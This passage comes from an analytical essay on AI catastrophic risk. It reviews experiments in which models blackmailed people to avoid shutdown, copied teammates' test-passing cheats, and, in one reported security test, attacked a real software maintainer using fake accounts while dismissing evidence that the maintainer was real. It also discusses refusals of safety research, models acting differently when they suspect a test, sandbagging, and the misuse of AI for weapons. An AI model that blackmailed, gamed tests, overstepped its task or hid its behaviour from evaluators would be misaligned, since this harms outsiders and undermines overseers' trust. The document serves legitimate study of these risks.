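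Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research has some of the same weaknesses: it relies too heavily on anecdotes, uses too few control conditions, offers vague theories, and attributes beliefs and desires to models without good reason. They accept that scheming is possible in principle and say they want better evidence because the risk should be taken seriously.

Critics of the blackmail experiment object mainly that its scenario was contrived. They point out that its designers acknowledged in supplementary material that it ruled out other ways of achieving the goal and put the model under strong pressure. If we locked people in a grocery shop for two days and counted how many ate the stock, we would learn that people can steal food, but not how often shoppers do. In the same way, a blackmail rate of 96% shows what a model will do in that situation, but is very weak evidence of how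 often models will blackmail people in an ordinary office.

They also ask for comparisons with harmless versions of the same conflict. For example, a researcher could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavered between them, nobody would consider it dangerous. But conflicting instructions could also explain why a model wavers between "finish these problems" and "allow yourself to be shut down". Without the dessert version, a researcher can't tell whether a model resists shutdown in particular or handles all conflicting instructions badly.

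The complaint about missing controls applies only partly to *Agentic Misalignment*, because Lynch and colleagues did run a version without either pressure. They did not run one that kept both pressures but gave the model an easy, honest way to respond, such as writing to a board member who had asked to hear objections to the shutdown. If blackmail had disappeared in that version, the experiment would have shown that models do harm when they lack such an option, which is much less alarming than a general readiness to do harm.

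Summerfield and colleagues add that models can play many roles, and that playing a gangster convincingly does not make an actor a criminal. This is a fair warning against inferring a model's "true" character from one scenario, but it matters less for impact. An agent with a working email account can send the same threat whether or not it is playing a role, and the harm to the recipient is the same.

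Later studies addressed parts of the critique. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to do the work. A larger set of AISI tests used 297 scenarios that varied the reason for the research, the method, and whether the research threatened the tested model's continued operation. People and AI graders reviewed the transcripts. The institute also started some models partway through a task, where earlier reasoning and actions already showed an intent to sabotage, to see whether they would continue.

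An absence of sabotage in a fairly realistic job is better evidence about ordinary use than a high rate of blackmail in an extreme scenario. But it is less reassuring than it could be, because harmful situations don't always look extreme.

### How one accepted cheat spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used an undramatic situation, with no affair, deadline or threat of replacement. An agent has to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that check its code contains a wrong answer. For example, a test might require 2 + 2 to equal 5. Correct code fails this test, so the agent can pass only by cheating, such as by adding a line that returns 5 whenever the inputs are 2 and 2. The instructions forbid this and tell the agent to stop and explain if it can't complete the task.

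Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round in which it worked. Vaid recorded each experiment's design and predictions in a project repository before running it. Software flagged suspicious code, and AI readers checked the flagged submissions without knowing which condition an agent had been in. Summerfield and colleagues had asked for these kinds of safeguards. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the detailed results mostly describe that model.

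When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced most of the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When agents in teams had an empty file and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. The sentence did not mention cheating, and many real projects have one like it.

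Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the file, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, against 4% of those who saw only honest work. Part of that gap could come from the problems themselves, if some were easier to cheat on than others. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the file and varied how many there were:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
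| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A teammate's cheat gives an agent a method, which adds to what the agent can do, and also suggests that the method is allowed. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents identical code with different labels. When the file described the cheat as accepted, 96% copied it. When an extra line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, 68% did. Because the code was the same, the difference of 28 percentage points must come from the apparent permission. But 68% is still very high, most likely because the agents had a working method in view.

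Rejecting a cheat therefore gave limited protection against other agents using it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat still used it. Honest failure also had some effect, as 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty file.

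Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels showing which code the system had accepted. One agent in each network always cheated, and 64 always submitted honest code. Among the other 191, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

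The habit carried over to new work more strongly when the agent could still read the earlier conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on another problem later in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The model's parameters never changed, so any lasting effect had to come from the text it was reading.

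Warnings reduced cheating, but their timing mattered. When an honest agent sent a message about the faulty test and the rule, the cheating rate was 20% if the file did not say whether the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% if the file said it had. Without labels, one cheating teammate led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Such a model can easily write a line that returns the expected answer, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain the result. The same situation led one capable model to cheat almost every time and another not to cheat at all, which means that its effect depends on the dispositions each model has after training. This does not seem to be a fixed difference between developers. Vaid cites work by Hu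 and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### A security test that reached real people

In July 2026, an AISI test showed that an agent given an ordinary assignment could go much further than cheating on a programming exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network, a standard kind of security exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The institute found that no real-world harm resulted.

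The model had internet access during the test, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests under permissive conditions to find out what models are capable of. To measure capability, the testers had to give the model a goal and some means of action, and those were enough for it to attack outsiders without being asked.

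Throughout the attack, the model referred to the maintainer as a "persona", as if they were part of the exercise. This suggests an innocent explanation, that the model didn't know the maintainer was a real person. If so, telling it should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by restarting the model just before it submitted the code, from a summary of its own work. They gave it up to 16 additional pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. A simulator answered the model's commands, so its actions could not affect anyone. They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels, from no additional information to all 16 pieces. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was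 within the scope of the exercise.

After about four additions, the model said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it carried on with the attack in every trial, even with all 16 additions. It usually stopped only when the researchers also inserted an explicit instruction not to attack, and it still went ahead in 3 of 25 trials.

The model could state that a real person would be harmed and still go ahead. A prohibition worked better than this information, which suggests that the model lacked an inhibition rather than knowledge. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such a prohibition would normally come in the instructions rather than in a summary, which may have weakened its effect. Even so, 12% is a worrying failure rate for such a plain order.

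Other models also acted inconsistently with what they said. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. This result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in three models (Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

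### When a goal distorts what an agent believes

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined why models thought the maintainer was simulated, and identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification. For example, Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because the maintainer used AI coding tools, although many real programmers use them. It also sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and therefore supported continuing. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm it.

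Anthropic found something similar in its assessment of four other incidents, in which a misconfigured security exercise left its models connected to the real internet. The company showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from one incident piece by piece, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than the copy that had worked on the exercise for hours.

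This complicates the view that capability, motivation and context are separate factors that multiply together, because the motivation to finish the task changed what the agent believed about its context. Giving such an agent accurate information about its situation is less of a safeguard than it seems, since the agent may find reasons to dismiss it.

Models also differed in what they responded to. In one of the four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran the case with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. An internal research model with roughly the capabilities of Mythos 5 stopped as soon as it realised it was attacking real systems. That may have been luck, since it carried on in most of the reruns.

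In the same month as the AISI test, OpenAI models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists the break-in among incidents in which the only instruction was to complete a security evaluation. People disagree about whether to call this "rogue" behaviour. The break-in meets part of Carlsmith's definition, because nobody intended it. But the models were pursuing the goal they had been given, and Archer and Suhendra's argument implies that a system that carries on with a task people started has not gone rogue.

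### Do newer models behave better?

To test whether the July attack was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. In each one, the model had already tried and failed to reach its assigned target. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main explanation in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
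|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be hard to carry out. Like the record of the employee in Carlsmith's example, GPT-5.5's clean record might not last if it became more skilled. The rates for OpenAI's models did rise with each more capable version, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest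 that practical barriers may partly explain both this pattern and the jump from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. The GPT-6 Astra figure should be treated with some caution because in 89% of runs the model wrote, correctly, that the results it was getting were fabricated.

The newest Anthropic models are the best evidence that capability can rise while this behaviour declines. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that the two organisations explain the decline differently. In its assessment of the other incidents, Anthropic hypothesises that changes to training caused much of the decline. It found that adding training aimed at good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Järviniemi and colleagues accept that the behaviour improved but can't tell whether the models became better behaved or better at spotting tests of their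 behaviour. The possibility of such a test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but far more often in those of the newer Anthropic models.

Both explanations may be true. But if awareness of the test accounts for much of the improvement, the experiments are measuring how models behave when they think they are being tested. Claude Opus 4's 6.5% blackmail rate in runs it took for a test shows how misleading that can be. Anthropic's replication of one of its incidents gives a less favorable comparison than the table. Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, in every case after stating that the environment was simulated.

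### How ordinary the triggers are

Together, the experiments leave little doubt that situation strongly affects behaviour. One model went from near-complete cooperation to blackmail in 96% of runs, and another went from rarely cheating to almost always cheating. Predictions of the harm these models would do based on their capability alone would have been badly wrong, and to that extent the claim about motivation and context is correct.

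But the safety inference holds only if the dangerous situations are rare or easy to avoid. The blackmail scenario is fairly rare, since few office assistants will discover an affair on the same afternoon they are due to be replaced. Vaid's conditions are common, because faulty tests, colleagues who take shortcuts and instructions about how work gets accepted are part of everyday programming. The security incidents fall in between. An assignment to break into a computer network is unusual, but it is not unusual for an assignment to turn out to be impossible by the permitted route.

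Anthropic thinks behaviour as bad as in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack. It also found that its newer live monitoring, which can block an action before it happens, would reliably have caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

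Rare situations can still lead to many harmful actions when a model is widely used. If a model carries out ten million tasks a day, one task in 100,000 contains a trigger, and the model does something harmful in half of those cases, it takes 50 harmful actions a day. A developer who tested the model on 1,000 randomly chosen tasks before release would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing a harmful action. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. The company has since added one.

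The same sensitivity can be used to reduce cheating. In Vaid's experiments, two warnings from honest teammates almost eliminated it, without any change to the model. Vaid recommends marking code as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. These measures take little effort, but they depend on someone knowing which feature of the situation matters. It would have been hard to guess from the instructions that a sentence about visible tests could raise the number of cheats from 4 in 68 to 30.

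## Catastrophes in which the AI has no harmful goal of its own

Nobody asked the OpenAI models to break into Hugging Face. An AI system can also cause harm by doing exactly what somebody asked, or by doing a useful job well when many such jobs together have a bad effect. The system doesn't need a harmful goal, a long time horizon or any interest in power in either case.

### When people supply the goal and the strategy

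Carlsmith's 2022 report is about systems that combine advanced capability with agentic planning and strategic awareness. But a person can supply the planning and the awareness. An intelligence agency might have an AI that is better than any human at breaking into computer networks and writing persuasive messages, but doesn't plan beyond the current request. The agency's officers choose which governments to target, decide when to act and when to avoid attention, and give the system one task at a time. They already wanted power and knew roughly how to get it, but lacked the skill that the AI now provides.

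People have already used software with no goals of its own to cause damage. Stuxnet, a computer worm that came to light in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Its makers chose the target, spent years planning the attack and supplied detailed intelligence about the plant. The worm had no understanding of why they wanted to attack it.

The officers and their AI together have all three of Carlsmith's properties, as in his scenario, but dividing the properties between them matters in practice. Officers have to meet, give orders and move money, and other agencies know how to look for that. Each officer also has time to direct only a limited number of systems. But the AI needs fewer abilities than in Carlsmith's scenario, so the danger could arrive sooner. Agents that plan for themselves have since narrowed that difference in timing. They also make misuse easier, because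 one person can hand over the planning and run many agents at once.

General AI might be misused in more ways than earlier technologies, which is one reply to the objection that people have always been able to misuse powerful technology. A missile can't forge documents or plan a propaganda campaign, for example, but a general AI system might help with both. AI is also much easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. Ease of copying matters most for models that anyone can download, since a company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests and close accounts.

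Whether giving AI the right goals would also prevent misuse depends on whose goals they are. An AI that faithfully does what its user wants is more useful to a murderer than one that doesn't. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, points out that dictators currently need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, for example. A capable system with no motivation of its own would have no such limits, so in a dictator's hands it would be more dangerous than a system that cared about the crowd.

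It is less clear whether people could use AI to cause an existential catastrophe and not just a terrible one. Dictators die and their successors quarrel, so humanity usually gets another chance. A ruler whose police and army were AI systems might escape some of these limits, and everyone else could permanently lose their influence over the future. This is possible, but it requires a regime that never breaks down, and nobody has shown that AI could provide one. A catastrophe that kills several million people requires much less, and several dictatorships have caused one without AI.

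### How many people have both the wish and the ability?

Amodei worries that large, established actors might use AI to seize power, and that individuals and small groups might use it to cause destruction. On the second risk, he quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned around 2000 of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

Amodei starts from the premise that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability, and he suspects that the two are negatively correlated. Someone able to start a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, and such people seldom want to kill strangers. There are rare exceptions, such as Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who sent bombs through the post for nearly two decades. Amodei fears that a very capable AI would give an expert's skill to people who have the motive but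 not the discipline.

The expected number of people with both traits is

$$E = N \times P(\text{wish}) \times P(\text{ability} \mid \text{wish})$$

where $N$ is the population and the last term is the share of people with the wish who also have the ability. Suppose that there are 100 million adults, that one in a million wants to cause mass deaths, and that one in 10,000 could do it. These numbers are invented.

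| Situation | People with the wish | Share of them with the ability | Expected number with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish and ability are independent | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| People with the wish are a tenth as likely to have the ability | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| AI gives the ability to a tenth of all adults, whatever they want | 100 | 1 in 10 | 10 |

The expected number of dangerous people rises ten-thousandfold from the second row to the third, even though nobody in the population has become more malicious. If each of the ten people in the third row had a 1% chance of succeeding in any given year, the chance of at least one success within ten years would be about 63%, compared with about 0.01% for the second row.

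A researcher could easily overlook the protection in the second row. With traits this rare, even a correlation of −0.00001 would mean that nobody had both, and no survey could distinguish that correlation from zero.

Amodei acknowledges evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict a negative correlation between ability and motive. He replies that if an attack takes great ability, those who succeed will be capable people even if most people with the motive are not. This explains the successful attackers better than it explains terrorists in general. But his conclusion holds even without a negative correlation, as long as most people with the motive lack the ability today. If people with the motive were twice as likely as others to have the ability, the expected number of people with both would start at 0.02 and still rise to about ten.

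Bostrom made a similar argument about technology in general in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. He thinks many cities would have been destroyed, because in a large enough population somebody will act out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He uses the term *apocalyptic residual* for people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. A technology could be harder to use and still threaten civilisation if a single success did enough damage. If a team of five needed a year to build one small bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort could kill billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years without far stronger policing. Bostrom does not claim that such a technology exists, and he leaves open whether one could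 be invented.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to Bostrom's treatment of the apocalyptic residual as a fixed group, because experience makes people join or leave it. He suggests that totalitarian regimes and ideologies produce a significant share of its members, and warns that the extra surveillance Bostrom considers could radicalise more people. The evidence for that share is thin, since his main example is a character in a Chinese novel who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. But his general point is sound. In the invented population, halving the number of people who wish to cause a catastrophe would halve the danger. Offsetting the spread of the ability to cause one would take a ten-thousandfold reduction, and nobody knows how to achieve that.

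The objection Amodei considers best is also about propensity, but in people. The attackers who would gain most from AI are often disturbed and impulsive. They may not want a weapon that could infect them, can't single out their enemies and takes months of patient work even with expert guidance. If each of the ten people in the last row had only a 1 in 100 chance of seeing the work through, the expected number who did would fall to 0.1.

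Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives change and some terrorists are patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. He also observes that murderers copy each other. Serial killings were more common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings in the following decades, without any new technology to explain the change. If copying explains it, a method could go unused for years and then attract imitators after one notorious case. A long period without attacks would then be weak evidence that people lack the motive.

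### Aum Shinrikyo

The calculation above counts individuals, but a group can combine one member's motive with another's skill and a third's money. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, did this on a scale that no other private group is known to have matched. Shoko Asahara founded it in Tokyo in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and Asahara had gone from predicting the apocalypse to trying to hasten it. That year the cult released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds. It had also spent years trying to make biological weapons, but these are not known to have harmed anyone.

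*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) bases its account of the cult's weapons programmes on interviews with former leaders and letters from them. Philipp Bleek, a nonproliferation specialist who worked on the early stages of that research, describes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* a group willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral research in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Members were clearly motivated too, since they kept trying after repeated failures and some had already committed murder for the cult.

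Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concludes from this failure that killing large numbers of people with biological weapons may be far harder than many claim. Asahara instead decided that American warnings about such weapons were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

Bad organisation is part of the explanation. Asahara's whims largely determined when the work resumed and what its goals were. When police arrested three leaders over a land fraud in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police didn't know about. Members also looked into earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. They tended to move on to the next stage without checking that the last one had worked. Only about a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the crimes, so few members could notice mistakes, and secrecy made it risky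 to ask an outsider.

The other part is tacit knowledge. The head of the biological programme had studied viruses but lacked practical experience with bacteria. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the interviews, said that such work requires "a hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Tasks outside biology also require practical knowledge. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites the sociologist Harry Collins's argument that people need some of it even to use a bread machine that comes with instructions.

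Bleek notes that the cult would probably have failed for several independent reasons, so it is hard to say which explanation matters more. The answer affects how much difference AI would make. A knowledgeable adviser that didn't need to be recruited or trusted with a secret would have been valuable to a group that could not consult outsiders, but it might not have helped a leader who ignored bad news. Aum supports the necessity claim in one respect, since the cult had plenty of motive and money but achieved little without the right kind of skill. However, it is a poor argument for the safety inference, because the cult mostly lacked capability, which AI could provide.

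In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) likewise warn against treating inexperience in the laboratory as a security strategy. They think biosecurity professionals may be relying on this barrier too heavily. They and their colleagues at SecureBio, which works on biological threats, have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

### Does AI help novices in the laboratory?

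Researchers can test whether AI can supply the missing skill. In the largest trial, held in the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of the time. For eight weeks, they worked on laboratory tasks that represented the skills a dangerous project would require.

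*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that AI made no significant difference to the main result, with 5.2% of the group that had AI completing the core tasks and 6.6% of the group without it. One of the study's organisers writes in a post for METR (2026) that this surprised most of the specialists and professional forecasters who had made predictions. They had reason to expect more, because OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of expert virologists on questions about solving problems in their own specialities.

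Those percentages correspond to roughly four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a significant difference. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also reports that the group with AI did better on 16 of 17 individual steps. This is suggestive, but many of the steps were attempted by the same people, so the whole pattern could have arisen because that group had slightly stronger participants. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements from the same period suggested that AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. The trial is too small to refute that estimate, though it doesn't support it.

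Tests on a computer give a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI clearly outperformed novices with only the internet, and even some experts. The obvious explanation for the gap is that AI provides explicit but not tacit knowledge. Participants' ratings in the laboratory trial fit this, since both groups found YouTube, where videos can show physical technique, more helpful than any single AI model.

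Besides tacit knowledge, the models' mistakes were an obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez et al., 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, which novices are badly placed to notice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. This obstacle shrinks as models improve, but the need for practice may not. It would take another trial to find out whether today's novices would succeed with the better advice.

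It is also unclear how closely the trial resembles a real attempt. Its participants may have used AI badly, since 40% never showed it a picture of their work, and someone with a strong motive might spend months learning to use it better. But the participants also had a working laboratory and did not have to work in secret. The trial also provides little evidence about what AI could do for people who already have training, like the virologist who ran Aum's biological programme.

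### Accidents in systems that work as designed

Some catastrophes would need no malicious person. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* distinguishes harms that somebody intends from accidents, and harms a system causes by failing from those it causes by succeeding at something people don't want. A powerful system can cause an accident even when it works.

In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the United States detonated a new type of hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Scientists had predicted an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tonnes of TNT, and 8 million at most. It came to 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one component of the fuel would contribute nothing. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Nobody wanted that outcome, and the scientists were among the most competent in the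 world, but they had underestimated the bomb's power.

Bostrom compares this case with an earlier calculation. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. Bostrom argues that humanity was lucky the mistake came in the later calculation.

Several systems can also cause an accident together even when each does its job. The sociologist Charles Perrow called such events "normal accidents" because he thought they were inevitable in complex systems whose parts react quickly to one another. *How might things go wrong even without an agentic AI?* gives the example of the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes. Automated trading programs were following their rules, and people could not react in time. The explainer also warns that people who rely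 on automation lose practice. A driver who seldom steers will be slow to take over in an emergency.

The main objection to expecting catastrophes from AI with no harmful goal is that people usually recover from accidents. In the 2010 flash crash, share prices regained most of their losses within the hour, and exchanges later tightened the rules that pause trading when prices move too fast. The trading programs weren't trying to evade those rules, as a power-seeking AI or a criminal might. To become catastrophic, an accident has to do its damage before anyone can intervene, or damage something that can't be restored. Few accidents meet that condition, though more could if people connected fast AI systems to weapons or the power grid. Greater capability adds to the danger because people give more important work to systems that have performed well.

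### Giving up control a little at a time

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains several stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction although no single person or machine is responsible. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make the best-developed argument of this kind, which is that people could lose power through incremental improvements in AI. They call this gradual disempowerment.

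Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have served people partly because institutions needed people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, economies and states can function with less human participation and have less reason to respond to what people want. These changes can reinforce each other. A company that grows rich by replacing its staff with AI can pay for lobbying and advertising that make further replacement easier. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose its influence this way, which would be an existential catastrophe.

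This resembles what Bostrom calls a Type-2b vulnerability, in which many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the combined harm is devastating. His example is a much worse version of global warming, which people contribute to by burning petrol even though they don't intend to heat the planet.

An ordinary motive such as saving money can be enough to leave every company worse off. Suppose that each of 1,000 companies can save 5 units of money by removing the last person who checks its AI's decisions, and that each removal costs society 20 units, spread evenly over all the companies. A company that removes its checker gains 5 units and bears only 0.02 units of the cost, so it comes out ahead whatever the others do. But if they all do it, each company gains 5 units and loses 20, ending up 15 units worse off.

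Critics reply that people will still own the AI systems, hold public office and choose what to read and watch. If the systems serve their owners honestly, the owners will know what is happening and can change course when they dislike the result. This is a serious objection to any version of the argument in which people lose control without noticing. It is weaker in the example of the companies, which could all fully understand the calculation and still have a reason to remove their checkers.

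But those companies would also have a reason to support a law that stopped them all, since each would be 15 units better off under it. Governments have often used such laws against pollution. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest where no such law is available, as between countries that fear falling behind each other, or where a government comes to depend on the companies it would have to restrain. The strength of these pressures will depend largely on politics, and nobody can infer it from the AI's capability.

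Even in these cases, somebody has to want something, such as lower costs or a working bomb, so the claim that motivation is necessary still holds. But the motivation doesn't have to be the AI's, and it can be common and respectable. In the invented population, one person in a million wanted to cause mass deaths, whereas almost every company wants to save money. The safety inference relies on the relevant motive staying rare or absent, so it offers some reassurance about people who want to cause mass deaths but almost none about companies cutting costs.

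## Why risk assessments start from capability

A government can make developers test what an AI system is able to do, but it can't find out how many people secretly want to cause mass deaths, and it can hardly forbid companies to want lower costs. AI companies and regulators have built most of their rules around capability tests. They set *capability thresholds*, the levels at which a developer has to add safeguards or stop. Each threshold usually covers one danger, such as help with biological weapons.

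The argument for starting risk assessments from capability is older than AI, and so is its main drawback. The approach can seem puzzling at first, because if the same model cooperates in one situation and resorts to blackmail in another, its capability is a poor guide to what it will do.

### Capabilities and intentions in military intelligence

Singer's formula for perceived threat multiplies capability by intent, but military planners have often preferred to rely on capability alone. A country's intentions can change overnight, for example after a coup, whereas a fleet of submarines takes years to build. Shipyards and airfields are also easier to observe than plans.

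In October 1973, Israel learned the danger of relying on judgments about an enemy's intentions. Its military intelligence service could see Egyptian troops gathering along the Suez Canal, but senior analysts thought an attack unlikely and took the build-up for an exercise, because they believed Egypt would not go to war until it had better aircraft and missiles. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. If the analysts had planned for what the assembled army could do, Israel might have called up its reserves sooner.

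Relying on capability can lead analysts to overestimate a threat. In the late 1950s, American estimates of the Soviet missile force depended heavily on how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union could build, and some forecast hundreds within a few years. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that new, lower estimates reflected what the Soviet Union probably would build. Critics accused the government of gambling with the country's survival, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in that year's presidential election. By late 1961, satellite photographs had helped to establish that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles in place, far fewer than the United States.

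Overestimating a military rival wastes money and can make the estimate come true, because the rival sees the other side arming, judges it by its capabilities too, and builds more weapons. Overestimating an AI model does not make the model more capable, so the mistake mostly leads to unnecessary safeguards and a less useful product. But competing developers and governments do react. A company that hears a competitor's model has crossed a dangerous threshold may hurry to build one of its own.

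### The argument from inability

A system that can't do something won't do it, whatever its goals are. Let $C$ mean that a model is able to cause a particular harm, and $H$ that it does cause it. Then

$$P(H) = P(C) \times P(H \mid C) \leq P(C)$$

If testers are 99% sure that a model can't break into a power company's network, they can put the chance that it will do so at no more than 1% without knowing anything about the model's motivation.

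Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* applies this reasoning to scheming. A scheming model would have to understand the setting it was working in and find ways around human oversight. The paper tests for those two abilities and argues that a model without them very likely can't scheme successfully.

However, a model may fail a test because the testers gave it poor instructions or too few tools. It may also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A claim that a model can't do something therefore often assumes that the model was trying, which is a claim about its motivation. The argument also stops working as models improve. Once a model passes the test, $P(C)$ is close to 1 and the risk depends almost entirely on $P(H \mid C)$, the chance that it will do the harm if it can.

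That chance is much harder to estimate. A single success proves that a model has a capability, but no number of well-behaved runs can rule out a propensity for misconduct. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, its true rate of misconduct could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). That limit applies only to situations like the ones in the tests, and in laboratory experiments, one sentence in the instructions can change the rate several times over. A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested.

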